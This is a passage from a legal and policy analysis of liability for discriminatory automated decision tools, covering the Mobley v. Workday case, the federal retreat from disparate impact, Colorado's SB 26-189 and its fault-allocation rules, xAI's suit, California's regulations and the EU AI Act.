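Workday denies the allegations, and no court has found that its software discriminated against anyone. In a Reuters report republished by Claims Journal, the company said that its software considers only job qualifications, that it tests its products for harm to protected groups, and that the software does not make hiring decisions. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

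The November filings concern three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third finds past applicants whom a recruiter might consider again. Workday, whose software is used by more than 11,500 organisations, says that two companies built the features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday concludes that a court would have to look at one job at a time to decide whether the company acted as an employer's agent.

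The socio-technical argument itself creates the difficult part of the case for the plaintiffs, because the more an outcome depends on how each employer uses a tool, the harder it is to try thousands of claims together. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job at each of two companies that use the same ranking software. If recruiters at the first company read only the top 50 applications, the software has in effect rejected 950 people. If recruiters at the second read all 1,000 and glance at the ranking afterwards, it has rejected nobody. Lin could respond by allowing a narrower class, perhaps of people who applied to companies that had switched on the same feature and used it in similar ways.

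Workday's comparison between employers is weak evidence that its features had no effect on older applicants, because most applications fail anyway. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. Suppose employers without the feature interviewed 5% of older applicants and employers with it interviewed 3%. An older applicant would be 40% less likely to get an interview where the feature was on, but her rejections per hundred applications would rise only from 95 to 97, a difference that a list of rejections can't reveal. The plaintiffs need success rates for comparable applicants, but according to Workday, the data they obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and the expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

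### The federal retreat from disparate impact

With the claims of intentional discrimination gone, Mobley's federal case depends on disparate impact, a doctrine the federal government no longer wants to enforce. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to the order, the doctrine treats any difference between groups as a sign of discrimination, which pressures employers to take race into account and balance their workforces to avoid being sued. The order describes this as unfair to individuals and unconstitutional.

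In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. The workers who filed them can still sue, but they have to pay for their own lawyers and experts. That December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

In lending, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, effective 21 July 2026, provides that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. The bureau relied mainly on the act's wording, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" traits such as race and sex but lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on when it found disparate impact in other statutes. Opponents answer that regulators had accepted such claims since the 1970s, and that Congress knew of the doctrine when it extended the act to race in 1976. They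 also argue that the rule lets a lender avoid liability for a biased scoring model unless someone can prove intent, which is rarely the cause of bias in machine learning.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so disparate-impact liability remains where Congress has enacted it or the Supreme Court has recognised it. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The Supreme Court has recognised it under the Fair Housing Act and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, though under the age law an employer can defend itself by showing a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have held that only employees, not applicants, can bring such claims under the age law, but their rulings do not bind courts in California. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are job-related and necessary.

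The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages but not car loans. If a bank used the same flawed proxy to score applicants for both, a borrower refused a mortgage could still sue over its disparate impact, while CarCorp's customers could not under the bureau's reading of the credit act. Those customers could ask a court to reject that reading, since judges no longer have to defer to an agency's view of an unclear statute. But the credit act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, which makes such a suit less attractive.

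The government is right that a company can reduce its legal risk by adjusting its results to make them equal across groups. Employers can defend a disparity if the practice is necessary for the business, but a trial is expensive even if they win. The government's argument is weaker when a company compares several equally accurate models and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups. Every applicant then faces the same rules, though someone who opposes any attention to race could still object to how the company chose those rules.

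### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado's 2024 AI act tried to make companies prevent discrimination before anyone sued. According to Byte Back (2026), it was the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. It would have required deployers to adopt a risk management policy and assess the impact of their systems every year (DCI Consulting, *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*). Under such a duty, the state could act against a careless company without first finding a particular victim.

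Legislators replaced the act before its start date of 30 June 2026, so it never took effect. The technology industry and Governor Jared Polis had called for changes since he signed it. The new bill, SB 26-189, went from introduction to signature in 13 days. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or public benefits. It requires developers to give deployers a description of the tool's intended uses, the categories of training data, its known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Developers must also tell deployers about important updates within a reasonable time, so an employer that audited a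 hiring tool in January would learn of an important change made in March.

The deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. If it turns someone down, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. That person can ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the data used. They can have factual errors corrected, but not scores or predictions. They can also ask for a human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, the power to change the decision and access to the main evidence, and must not simply default to the tool's output.

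Lawyers have brought few cases over hiring software, partly because applicants don't know when employers use it. These notices tell them, and a letter naming the tool and its developer could help people rejected by different employers find each other. But each letter describes only one applicant's case, and finding a disparity requires comparing many cases.

The new act also drops the duty to look for disparities. Developers must disclose the limitations and risks they know about, so a developer that never compares results for men and women has nothing to disclose about any difference. The strongest remaining reason to test is the threat of a lawsuit under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law, which the act leaves in place. Following the act is not a defence in such a case.

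Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York's experience with its hiring law suggests that this may not be enough.

### How Colorado divides fault

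The act requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer according to their "relative fault" when someone sues over discrimination under Colorado law and a covered tool materially influenced the decision. Both can therefore be at fault for the same decision. By contrast, Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes Polis's earlier proposal as making developers liable when customers used a tool as designed, and deployers liable instead when they modified or misused it.

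Suppose a supplier sells the call-centre company a tool for ranking applicants. The supplier knows that the supervisors' ratings in the tool's training data are biased against women but does not tell the company. The company sees that the tool is advancing few women and does nothing. A rejected applicant wins $100,000 in damages, and the court assigns 60% of the fault to the supplier and 40% to the company.

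| Situation | Supplier owes | Company owes |
|---|---|---|
| The company used the tool to rank applicants, as the supplier intended | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| The same, but the contract made the company cover the supplier's damages | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| The company used the tool to set pay, which the supplier never intended, advertised or agreed to | $0 | $100,000 |

The second row comes from a section that voids contract terms requiring one party to cover the other's liability for the other's own discriminatory conduct. Without that section, a powerful supplier could accept 60% of the fault and still make its customer pay the full amount. A supplier that met its documentation duties can still protect itself by contract against liability for uses it did not intend, and either party can buy insurance.

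The third row gives suppliers a reason to define their products' uses narrowly, which limits their liability but also gives customers a clearer warning. Intended uses include whatever the supplier advertised or configured, which prevents some evasion. A supplier that forbids a use in its terms but promotes it in its sales material would have trouble claiming that it never intended that use.

If the supplier in the first row went bankrupt, the applicant might collect only $40,000. The act does not make each party liable for the whole sum, but it does not change any existing law that does. It also gives courts no method for calculating a share such as 60%. Courts cannot simply use causal shares, because these do not always add up to 100%, as the invented hospital example showed. Judges will need to weigh what each party knew and could have done.

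The act exempts some companies further up the supply chain. A company that makes a component, such as a language model, does not count as a developer if someone builds the component into a hiring tool without the company's actual knowledge. This protects firms that could not have known, but it also gives firms a reason to avoid finding out.

### The draft rules

Both the duties to applicants and the developer's share of liability depend on whether software "materially influences" a decision. The act requires that the output be more than a trivial factor and that it affect the outcome. The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and review by 1 January 2027, and may further define "materially influences". His department published a first draft in August 2026 in which, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*,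 it asked the public to choose between two tests.

The revised draft of 6 October creates a presumption that the software's output about a person influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at the output and the decision agreed with it. The deployer can rebut this, for instance by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalises tools for being accurate.

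The Wisconsin trial gives that objection some support. Decisions there matched the algorithm's advice nearly as often when the commissioner had not seen it, so a presumption based on agreement would have covered many decisions that the advice did not change. But nobody could have known which decisions the advice had changed, and an applicant is much less able to find out than the employer. It is reasonable to put the burden on the party with the records if a careful reviewer's notes are enough to meet it.

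Crenshaw also opposes a requirement to name each source of personal data, including sources a vendor used, and asks for at least a year to prepare. The department has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Consumer groups, by contrast, find the draft rules too lenient. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, told a public hearing on 26 October that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

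### xAI's suit

A court may give businesses their extra time. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general over the 2024 act. It argued that the act violated free speech by forcing developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also challenged the act's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, its first lawsuit aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. The department argued that deployers afraid of liability would treat people differently by race, because they would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared.

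All the parties asked for a pause while legislators rewrote the law, and on 27 April a magistrate judge granted it. The order, reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 act or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, which includes SB 26-189. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of final rules to file a motion, and the pause covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

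If the state adopts its rules on 31 December, xAI can wait until 28 January 2027. If the court then takes until June to decide, the attorney general could never penalise a company for failing to explain a rejection in March. Unless the court changes its order, the new duties will therefore exist from 1 January, but nobody will be able to enforce them. The order does not restrain private plaintiffs, so the division of fault can still apply in discrimination suits over decisions made from 1 January.

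SB 26-189 has neither the duty of reasonable care nor the diversity exemption, so most of what the suit originally challenged is gone. xAI would have to direct its speech argument at something else, perhaps the documents developers must supply. The federal government's opposition has continued, though. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a new federal proposal singled out the Colorado act, even though the state had already repealed it.

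### California's two sets of rules

California's civil rights and privacy regulators each cover part of this area. The state's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply its ban on discrimination to automated systems and treat a company as an employer's agent if it performs a task such as screening applicants for the employer. This is roughly the theory Lin accepted in Mobley's case. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. Unlike Colorado's act, the regulations also make evidence of whether a tool was tested for bias relevant when an applicant sues, so an employer that never tested its tool may have to explain why.

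The privacy rules, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, bind the business that uses the software. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, finds that they reach fewer organisations than Colorado's act. They cover a business only if its annual revenue is above roughly $28 million, it handles the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or it earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's act has no such thresholds and also covers non-profit organisations.

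The two states also differ on how large a role the software must play before their rules apply. California's privacy rules apply when it "substantially replaces" human judgement. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. Suppose the call-centre company's recruiters do all this but still interview mostly high scorers. California's privacy rules wouldn't cover the company, but in Colorado the score would probably count as a material influence. California therefore relies on human review as a safeguard in the same cases where the experiments found its effects to be uneven.

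Where California's privacy rules do apply, they give people more protection. Before a business uses the software, it must explain how the software works. It must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that only assess a person's ability to do a job, as long as they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception would be wise to have test results showing that its tool meets both conditions.

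### Providers and deployers in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is closer to Colorado's abandoned approach. It treats software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk and places most duties on the "provider", the company that develops or commissions a system and sells it under its own name. The provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and assess whether it complies before putting it on the market.

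The data governance article covers many of the decisions that cause disparate outcomes. Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for, and providers must examine them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The developer of the American health algorithm would have had to state that it was using cost to represent medical need, an assumption that Obermeyer and colleagues showed to be wrong. Providers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, if they can't otherwise detect and correct bias.

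Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative. Public bodies and companies that score credit must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system, but ordinary private employers need not. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or puts another system to a high-risk use. An employer that adapted a general writing assistant to rank applicants could therefore become a provider. The supplier's intended use also matters in Colorado, but a deployer that departs from it there bears a larger share of the damages instead.

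National authorities enforce these duties and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People affected by a decision can complain to an authority and ask the deployer to explain the system's role, but the AI Act gives them no right to damages. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. The EU's new rules on defective products cover software, but they do not compensate people for discrimination alone. A rejected applicant seeking compensation has to rely on national equality law, which prohibits indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

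The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, after work on the technical standards had fallen behind. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

European data protection law already applies to some suppliers. In a 2023 case before the EU's Court of Justice, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. Workday makes much the same argument, and in both jurisdictions the supplier's responsibility depends on what the customer does with the score.
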